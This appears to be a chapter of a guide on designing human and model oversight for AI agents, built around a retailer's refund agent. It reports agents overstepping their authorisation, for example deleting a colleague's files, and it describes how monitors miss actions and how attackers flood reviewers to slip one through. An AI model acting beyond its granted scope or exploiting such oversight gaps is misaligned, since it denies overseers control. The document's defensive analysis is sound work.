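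Binding can also be too strict. If a customer's refund is in another currency, its dollar value may change by a few cents between approval and payment. Sending it back to the manager each time would add to the routine requests that wear approvers down. The manager can instead approve a maximum, such as "up to $81", while the order and the recipient stay exact. This should apply only to values that are expected to vary.

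### Signed mandates for purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, ties a purchase to the buyer's approval when several companies are involved. When an agent shops for someone, the merchant and the payment companies can't see the conversation where that person agreed to buy. AP2 gives them a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the person authorised. The signature shows who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since.

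AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. A hash of the merchant's signed checkout ties both to one purchase, so the agent can't use a mandate for a $60 pair of shoes to buy a $90 pair.

When the person is present, a purchase runs as follows:

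1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen on which the person sees the purchase and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs the mandates.
3. The company that holds the person's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
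4. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the current cart and starts the payment.
5. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it forbids any language model from running the trusted surface and requires ordinary deterministic code to do all the checking. This means the display doesn't rely on the agent's account of the action. But the agent still drafts the content, so a person who signs without reading it can approve the agent's mistake.

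If the person doesn't want to be present for the purchase, they approve conditions instead of a finished purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent first repeats back its understanding of the request. The person then signs "open" mandates that list conditions such as the permitted merchants, the acceptable items and the budget. These mandates also name the agent's cryptographic key, so that another agent can't use them. Once the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The merchant receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates and checks that the cart meets the conditions in the open one. The payment companies check the mandates they receive in the same way.

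The conditions can be precise. In one example from the documentation, the person allows one pair of shoes in either of two styles, and one pair of socks. A cart with both styles fails, and so does a cart with shoes and no socks. If a merchant can't tell whether an order meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the person back to approve the finished purchase.

Nobody reviews the individual purchase under an open mandate, as with the retailer's $50 cap, so the agent decides anything the person forgot to specify. A price ceiling won't stop the agent from buying the wrong size, but the list of acceptable items will if it specifies the size, as it does in the documentation's sample mandate.

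The sample expires after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, but waiting for a price to drop could take weeks, during which the person may buy the shoes elsewhere and forget about the mandate. To prevent the agent from completing several purchases on one authorisation, the specification forbids it from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. Since that rule is addressed to the agent, a payment company would be wise to keep its own record of used mandates.

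The AP2 roadmap limited version 0.1 to purchases made with the person present. The current specification, version 0.2, adds purchases made in the person's absence, but does not yet cover an agent that passes a mandate on to another agent. Google released it alongside *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, which announced the protocol's transfer to an industry association that sets standards for secure logins. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance said that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would develop specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard contributed. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify that consent as evidence.

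Card companies don't yet have a settled way to pass this evidence along. EMVCo, the body that manages chip card specifications, has published a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. A merchant that accepts orders from agents may therefore hold a valid mandate that the customer's bank never sees.

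AP2 covers purchases, so the retailer would have to build its own version for refunds. The manager's approval of an $80 refund would resemble a closed mandate, signed through the manager's login and valid for one order. The rule for refunds up to $50 would resemble an open mandate, with a limit on the daily total and an expiry date, so that someone has to review the rule before renewing it.

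## Plan how much review people can do well

A good approval screen takes time to read. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, people using the consent ledger needed about half a minute per decision, and a manager at the retailer could face hundreds of decisions a day. If every extra request makes the manager read the next one less carefully, sending more actions for approval can let more harm through.

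### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and cockpits. Designers automate a job because a computer does it better than the operator. They then ask the operator to watch for the computer's mistakes and take over when it fails, but automation makes the operator worse at both tasks.

Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have lost the skill to run the process by hand. Operators also become less aware of the current situation. Those who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way, and a failure usually demands more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills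 they had learned from manual work, which later generations would never acquire. At the retailer, a manager who used to work out refunds personally may know that one courier often marks parcels as delivered a day early, but a manager hired after the agent was introduced has had little chance to learn that.

Watching is hard even for a skilled person. Bainbridge cites research showing that highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

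An approval gate avoids part of the difficulty because it interrupts the manager instead of relying on the manager to notice something. But when nearly every request is harmless, reviewing them is dull, and the manager can start clicking "approve" without thinking, like someone copying numbers into a log.

In another of her ironies, Bainbridge asks how a human can decide which of a computer's decisions to accept if the computer took over because human judgment wasn't good enough. This applies less to the refund agent, because the retailer uses it mainly to save time, and a manager with the courier's record can still tell whether a parcel arrived.

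### Automation bias and habituation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect a reviewer's decision on the first request of the day. With habituation, people gradually stop responding to a warning they have seen many times. Approval fatigue is mostly habituation, though overload and boredom may add to it.

Hospitals have years of data on this, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions and records whether they override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings on average. Yet clinicians who later checked the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, often because the patient had already tolerated the drug.

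Two of the studies show that the override rate alone is a poor measure of how well doctors respond to alerts. In an intensive care unit, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and the checkers considered 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. In a study of outpatients, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. That is roughly 10 wrong overrides per 100 alerts in the first study and 55 in the second, even though doctors in the second study overrode alerts less often.

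The remedy depends on why people stop responding to alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes. One is cognitive overload from the amount and complexity of work, and the other is desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient visit, and by 10% for every 5% increase in repeated alerts.

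The popular idea that people's decisions get worse as they make more of them has weaker support. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence of this in medical judgments at a national telephone advice service. That result may not apply to repetitive approvals such as refund requests, because callers' problems vary more. If habit is the main cause of approval fatigue, breaks will help less than removing routine requests or making unusual ones look different.

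Fatigue is only part of the problem. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, people missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

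Many users have chosen to see fewer permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are narrow, but 5% of users allow any command, and another 43% allow every command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission prompts.

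Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a model reviewer, so it had a reason to present the prompts as ineffective. It does acknowledge that most of them probably concern safe, routine commands, and this makes the 97% hard to interpret. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A perfect reviewer would then approve 99.9%, which is more than Claude Code's users do. An approval rate of 97% could come from either of these reviewers:

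- One reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random, which stops 3% of the harmful ones.
- The other reads everything, stops every harmful request, and wrongly refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones.

The approval rate therefore doesn't show the catch rate, which can be measured only on cases where someone already knows the right answer.

The difference between prompts and plans is more informative. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design, so the 39% isn't a catch rate either. But it shows that people using the same product will object when asked about something they understand and care about. Wang and colleagues list agents, including the coding agent Devin, that ask for approval of a plan instead of each step.

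An agent can depart from a plan after a person approves it, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Large refunds would therefore still need their own approval.

Developers' accounts suggest that they review some permission requests more carefully than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A sensible gate would make those requests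 stand out, since people are already trying to find them.

Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A developer who has clicked "approve" 50 times to get on with the work hasn't necessarily decided that the 51st command should run without asking. If the tool then offers a permanent approval rule, the developer may accept it out of fatigue.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

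*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens if reviewers get worse as requests pile up. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which Turan labelled dangerous. A guard that combines fixed rules with a language model gives each action a risk score. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest run immediately.

The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

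max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

where the load is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each further one. Reliability is down to 60% at the 45th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

Harm can pass because the guard never asked or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the guard's threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second, so the safest setting lies somewhere in between:

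| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending a dangerous action to the reviewer always helps with that action, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five. But while the reviewer's reliability is falling, each harmless request lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous one by two percentage points. If 20 dangerous requests are still to come, one unnecessary request causes the reviewer to miss 0.4 more of them on average.

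The best setting still sends the reviewer 80 requests, far more than the capacity of 25, because the guard is so poor at detecting danger that a tired reviewer is better than none. Capacity here is the point where review quality starts to fall, and an organisation with a weak guard may have good reason to exceed it.

The order of requests also matters. By the same formula, if the reviewer saw every request, with all 83 dangerous actions first, about 37% of those actions would pass, compared with 42% in the table. No real guard could sort that well. But a retailer that holds refunds overnight can put the riskiest first, while a live gate has to take requests in the order they arrive.

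These results come from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, and Turan says the benefit of escalating less follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, and never recovers, however long the gap between requests. Because two thirds of the actions are dangerous, the 42% and 57% don't predict what would happen in an office. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the reviewer would see many more routine requests before each harmful one, so fatigue could do more damage than in the simulation. But a guard would probably find ordinary work easier to sort than Turan's deliberately difficult examples.

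Evidence from people also complicates the idea that fewer requests mean better review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who decided on all 18 actions approved 40% of those seven. They were selective, with 88% allowing an unrequested phone call to the airport but only 21% allowing a public post saying they were travelling.

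Another group wrote standing rules first, then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and approved 67% of the overreaching requests among them. The comparison is rough because their rules had already allowed or blocked some actions, and because people may be happy with an action they didn't request, such as a phone call. Still, seeing fewer prompts didn't make this group more careful. Once the retailer has removed its routine requests, it should check whether managers spend more time on the rest.

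### Flooding the reviewer on purpose

If people do tire, an attacker can exploit it. Turan simulated an attack that hides one malicious action among harmless ones, again with a capacity of 25. When the guard sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack began to work only at about 100 harmless actions.

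*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to cause it. A fraudster could try this on the retailer without any technical skill by filing dozens of believable $60 complaints before one for $900. It would help to limit how many requests one customer or address can submit, and to have the largest refunds reviewed by someone who hasn't spent the morning on small ones.

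### How many hours the queue needs

If an agent's work produces 720 approval requests, a number from a source covered in the discussion of whether to use a person or a model as reviewer, a person would need about 6.6 hours to review them at 33.2 seconds each, the median with the consent ledger. If other checks settle all but three, the person would need less than two minutes.

| Time per request | 720 requests | 3 requests |
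|---|---|---|
| 16.3 seconds (conventional prompt) | 3.3 hours | 49 seconds |
| 33.2 seconds (consent ledger) | 6.6 hours | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 3 minutes (opening the order and the courier's record) | 36 hours | 9 minutes |

In theory, one person could handle 720 requests in a working day with the ledger. But the 33.2 seconds is a median, and a few difficult cases could push the average well above it. It also comes from people who made only 12 decisions each, and no one has shown that a reviewer can keep up that standard for six hours. Turan knows of no measured fatigue curve for reviewing agents' actions.

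The organisation therefore has to estimate how many hours of careful review a person can do in a day. If a person can do two (an invented figure), 6.6 hours of requests need four people. If the budget covers only one, that person will either fall behind or speed up, and speeding up is harder to notice.

It is often better to do the calculation in reverse, starting with the time available for review. A manager at the retailer who has two hours a day for three-minute reviews can do 40. The agent proposes 200 refunds a day, so the approval rule should send about 40 of them to the manager. The rule that compares the loss prevented with the cost of review can still decide which refunds are worth checking, but if it selects 90, the manager should get the 40 where the chance of harm times the possible loss is greatest. The other 50 need a different check, such as a tighter limit or checking a sample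 after payment. If more than 40 refunds a day can't go out without approval, the retailer has to pay for more review or let the agent do less.

This plan shouldn't be based on an average day if requests arrive in bursts. After a warehouse fire, 300 complaints might come in one afternoon. The software should let them wait, and the manager's targets should allow for the delay. A target of answering every request within ten minutes would reward the manager for answering requests without reading them.

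### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using and supervising agents wears down the abilities that good supervision needs. They extend Bainbridge's argument to language models. The user of an agent has to pursue a goal, grant permissions, follow a long stream of steps and foresee their consequences, all at once. People manage this with shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and newcomers may never gain it.

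Training could make matters worse if a developer treats approvals as a sign that an agent did well, because careless approvals then reward whatever was easy to approve. Over time the agent could learn to write confident summaries and plans that people can skim, even if nobody intends this. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk but don't measure it in any deployed agent.

They answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They add that agents are improving faster than research can track their effects.

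Clearer explanations and better logs can help reviewers, but they don't fully solve the problem. The consent ledger cut the approval of unsafe requests by more than half, but reviewers still approved about a quarter of them. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that such tools help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can make up for a reviewer who has worked too long or lacks the expertise.

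The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The paper responds that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that rules already in force require oversight. It also argues that training on people's preferences is unlikely to produce that reliability, since people tend to prefer agreeable, confident answers even when these encourage overreliance.

The objection about adaptation seems the hardest to dismiss. The evidence for long-term decline comes largely from related activities, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. For evidence about people who supervise agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post. The rise in approvals among experienced reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* fits their argument, but it could also mean that the agents improved or that the reviewers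 learned which agents to trust. An organisation can measure whether its own reviewers are getting worse without settling the question.

### Remedies, and which ones researchers have tested

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, but they present no experiment of their own. Four of them are practical for the retailer, and the research they cite for these comes mostly from other kinds of work:

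| Remedy | What the retailer would do | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Slip known bad refunds into the queue | Studied as a measure of airport baggage screeners |
| Rotation | Move managers between approvals and refunds worked out by hand | Studied in the monitoring of automated systems |
| Committing to a view first | Have the manager record a decision before seeing the agent's | Related methods reduced overreliance on AI advice in an experiment |
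| Separated roles | Keep approvals away from anyone who gains from a fast yes | Long practice in banks, but no experiment cited |

**Planted errors** are the most useful because they measure the catch rate directly. Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screener reacts. The retailer could plant a refund for a parcel that the courier's record shows as delivered, and have the payment code block it even if the manager approves it.

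If one request in 100 is planted, a queue of 720 a day yields about 20 tests in three days. A manager who catches 17 of the 20 has an estimated catch rate of 85%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 97%. That is precise enough to tell a good reviewer from one who stops 13.6% of dangerous actions, but not to rank two good reviewers. Over several weeks, the retailer could also compare test results from the start and end of each session and replace the fatigue curve Turan assumed with its own.

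Bainbridge warns that if designers artificially raise the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, the operators stop trusting the system. In one study she cites, operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work. The retailer should therefore keep planted errors rare, tell managers that they exist, and reveal each one straight after the decision. Even then, the test may overestimate how many real errors managers catch, because managers who expect a test may read more carefully. Invented errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so copies of past mistakes make better tests.

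Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for shorter review times while the approval rate stays the same, which is easy to record. A manager who approves a refund in nine seconds hasn't opened the courier's record. They also propose checking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, but say this idea is new and untested. They warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. The retailer could reduce both risks by using the results to change workloads and screens, not to decide pay.

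**Committing to a view first** prevents anchoring, in which seeing the agent's answer makes people more likely to agree with it. The manager reads the complaint and the courier's record, enters "refund", "replace" or "refuse", and only then sees the proposal. In the experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. These reduced overreliance, but users may like such systems less. Deciding first takes nearly as long as doing the job without an agent, so it suits the largest refunds or a random sample better than the whole queue.

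**Separating roles** matters most where the approver wants the action to go ahead. A manager whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly has a reason to approve refunds without reading them. Moving the approvals to the accounts team removes that incentive, but it doesn't reduce the number of refunds to review.

**Rotation** deals with the slower loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, and Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. The retailer could have each manager settle five complaints a day from scratch. If the agent separately proposes answers to the same five, and nobody sees them until the manager has finished, the retailer can use the disagreements to find where the agent or the manager is going wrong.

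## Choose between a person and a model as reviewer

A retailer that can't pay for enough managers can give some reviews to a model reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't tire after 50 requests, and each check costs far less than three minutes of a manager's time. But it can judge an action only by what it is shown, which may leave out something the manager knows. Most of the evidence on model reviewers comes from coding agents, whose makers have gone furthest in replacing human reviewers with models.

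### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

In auto mode, Claude Code passes the agent's riskier actions to a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an action goes through these steps:

1. The software applies the user's fixed rules. It ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that covers every Python command.
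2. Tools that only read or search files run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because the programmer can inspect them later with version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to a fast filter. The filter answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons before it decides.
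5. If the classifier still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. An agent might write that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion, and a reviewer given this explanation could accept the claim. Tool results can contain planted text. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of overreaching actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

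With this design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or guessed it.

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the reasoning stage cut this to 0.4%. But the reasoning stage also cleared some actions that the filter had rightly flagged. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. With so few cases, the true share missed with both stages could be from about 8% to 30%.

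In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the instructions that fixes this and whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

When harmful actions are rare, even a false refusal rate of 0.4% produces more wrong blocks than right ones. If one action in a thousand is harmful (an invented rate), 10,000 actions would lead to about 40 wrong blocks and eight right ones. The agent usually finds another way after a block, so most of those 40 would require only one retry each. They would be much more disruptive in a system that stopped work and called a manager each time.

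### Auto-review in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer sees only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Without the reviewer, Codex would have asked a person about each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

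Most of that reduction from 10,000 actions to three questions comes from the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation therefore advises users who see too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

As with human reviewers, a model's 99% approval rate doesn't show what share of overreaching actions it stops. OpenAI measured that share on synthetic cases, where its reviewer stopped 90.3%. This doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier, which stopped 83% of real overreaching actions, because synthetic cases may be easier to recognise. OpenAI's figure for harmless work may understate the reviewer's accuracy, because it compares the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. If a tired user had approved something harmful, a correct denial would count as an error.

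The coding tool Cursor has its own Auto-review, which Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* as a small agent that can open files before it decides. For example, it can read a script before judging a command to run it. Cursor tested Auto-review on 6,122 labelled actions from its employees' work, plus invented dangerous ones. The developers also ran the same cases repeatedly, because a reviewer that allows an action six times and blocks it four times usually has an unclear policy.

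| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without model review | Reads, and edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox allows | Actions covered by an allowlist or sandbox |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages and tool calls | The same, plus tool results and the agent's visible updates | The action in context, plus project files it opens |
| Blocks | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
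| Published catch rate for overreach | 83% of 52 real actions | 90.3% of synthetic cases | None |

The percentages of blocked actions have different denominators, so you can't use them to rank the products. About 7% of Cursor chats interrupted the user at least once, which may be a more useful number for that product.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes another design, which first runs each shell command in a copy of the system and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, the software restores the copy. This helps when a command's effect isn't clear from its text, but a refund can't be tested this way because it moves real money.

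### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest comparison of people with a model reviewer in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

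Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier's block rate stayed flat in long sessions, while the testers' fell from about 17% to 5%.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
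|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6%, or about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so the two catch rates can't be combined as if the checks were independent. Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the 937 that the classifier stopped alone.

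In the earlier example, one payment in a thousand is harmful and loses $5,000. If a person with these results reviewed every payment after the classifier, the review would cost about $2 per payment and prevent about three cents of loss.

The order of the two checks matters even more. Suppose an organisation sends everything the classifier blocks to a person, who makes the final decision. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If they did the same here, this setup would stop only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, slightly fewer than the testers stopped alone. In practice, people would probably check a rare request marked as blocked more carefully than a routine prompt. Even so, the screen should show why the classifier blocked the command, and the person should not be able to override the most serious blocks with one click.

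### How far the 13.6% can be trusted

Anthropic had an interest in this result, and it hasn't published the commands or said how many different ones the testers saw. If there were only a few, the 116 misses could come from one or two commands that the classifier kept allowing, and the overlap would be much less certain.

The testers also had nothing at stake, because they worked in an environment set up for the study, where any deleted database belonged to no one. A programmer with years of work on the machine would probably read more carefully and would know which folders matter. But real programmers answer prompts for months, and the study covered only single sessions.

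People did better in other studies. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the screen they saw. Their task was to approve or deny requests, whereas Anthropic's testers believed they were there to code. In the study by Yan, people who decided on every action blocked about six percentage points more of the overreaching actions than a model reviewer did. That difference could easily be chance, since the study spread 113 people over three groups, but the result is still very different from 13.6% against 89%.

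The 13.6% is therefore best read as an estimate for people interrupted during other work. It is a concern for a retailer whose managers approve refunds between phone calls. It is probably far too low for someone who has set aside an hour to check ten large refunds with the courier's record open.

The classifier's result is also limited, because the commands were clearly dangerous, the kind it should detect most easily. Its 83% on real overreaching actions is the better guide to ordinary mistakes, but neither figure comes from payments.

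### Real sessions and red-team tests

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

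These sessions had real users with something to lose, which answers one objection to the experiment. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often each mode leads to harm overall. As an invented example, suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode would look better in Anthropic's comparison even though slightly more of its sessions involved serious harm.

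At the time, users also chose whether to switch on auto mode, so those who did may have had safer projects or better backups, or may have given the agent clearer instructions. An organisation could avoid both problems by assigning teams to a mode at random and counting harmful actions across all their sessions.

Anthropic had two outside firms attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

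Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. Most of this gap comes from the agents themselves. Without a reviewer, the average success rate was 0.09% against the same Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Codex's safeguards made a larger difference than Anthropic's reviewer, cutting successful attacks by about two thirds, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

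The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wrote after the announcement that he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He would rather run agents without access to the data and tools that could cause harm.

### A reviewer can't enforce a limit nobody stated

An independent test from November 2026 gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a list of what the agent was allowed to change. The reviewers approved 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Codex's reviewer blocked authorised actions slightly more often (10%) than unauthorised ones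 (7%), though the difference could be due to chance.

In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approved the deletion. The benchmark's rules allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't said so. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. No reviewer could have known these rules, so the high miss rates mainly reflect missing information. The rates also come from tasks chosen for their unclear limits, so they shouldn't be taken as rates for ordinary work.

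The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. They resubmitted the same actions:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

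(The "before" figures differ from the first run because the reviewers don't always repeat their decisions.)

A stronger model was no substitute for that sentence. Replacing the reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code with better models from the same companies didn't reduce misses. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. With the stronger model, it also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23, so the catch rate alone would have made the change look better than it was.

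Showing the reviewer more evidence helped only when the reviewer had a rule to apply. In a common test procedure with nine models, the miss rate was about the same with the original requests alone (58%) as with tool results added (62%). With the limits stated, adding tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. Similarly, a retailer's reviewer could look up who owns an order, but this helps only if the policy says that a refund must go to the owner.

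The same sentence helped the agents. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Writing down the limits takes little effort, and the retailer should do it before paying for a better reviewer.

It also suggests that a person is hard to replace when the right decision depends on something nobody has written down. The user who asked for the clean-up knew who owned which files. A manager may know that a customer's parcels keep going to a neighbour, or that the company has promised a supplier not to cancel orders this week. In such cases, the choice is between asking the person who knows and writing the information down.

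### Adding more agents as reviewers

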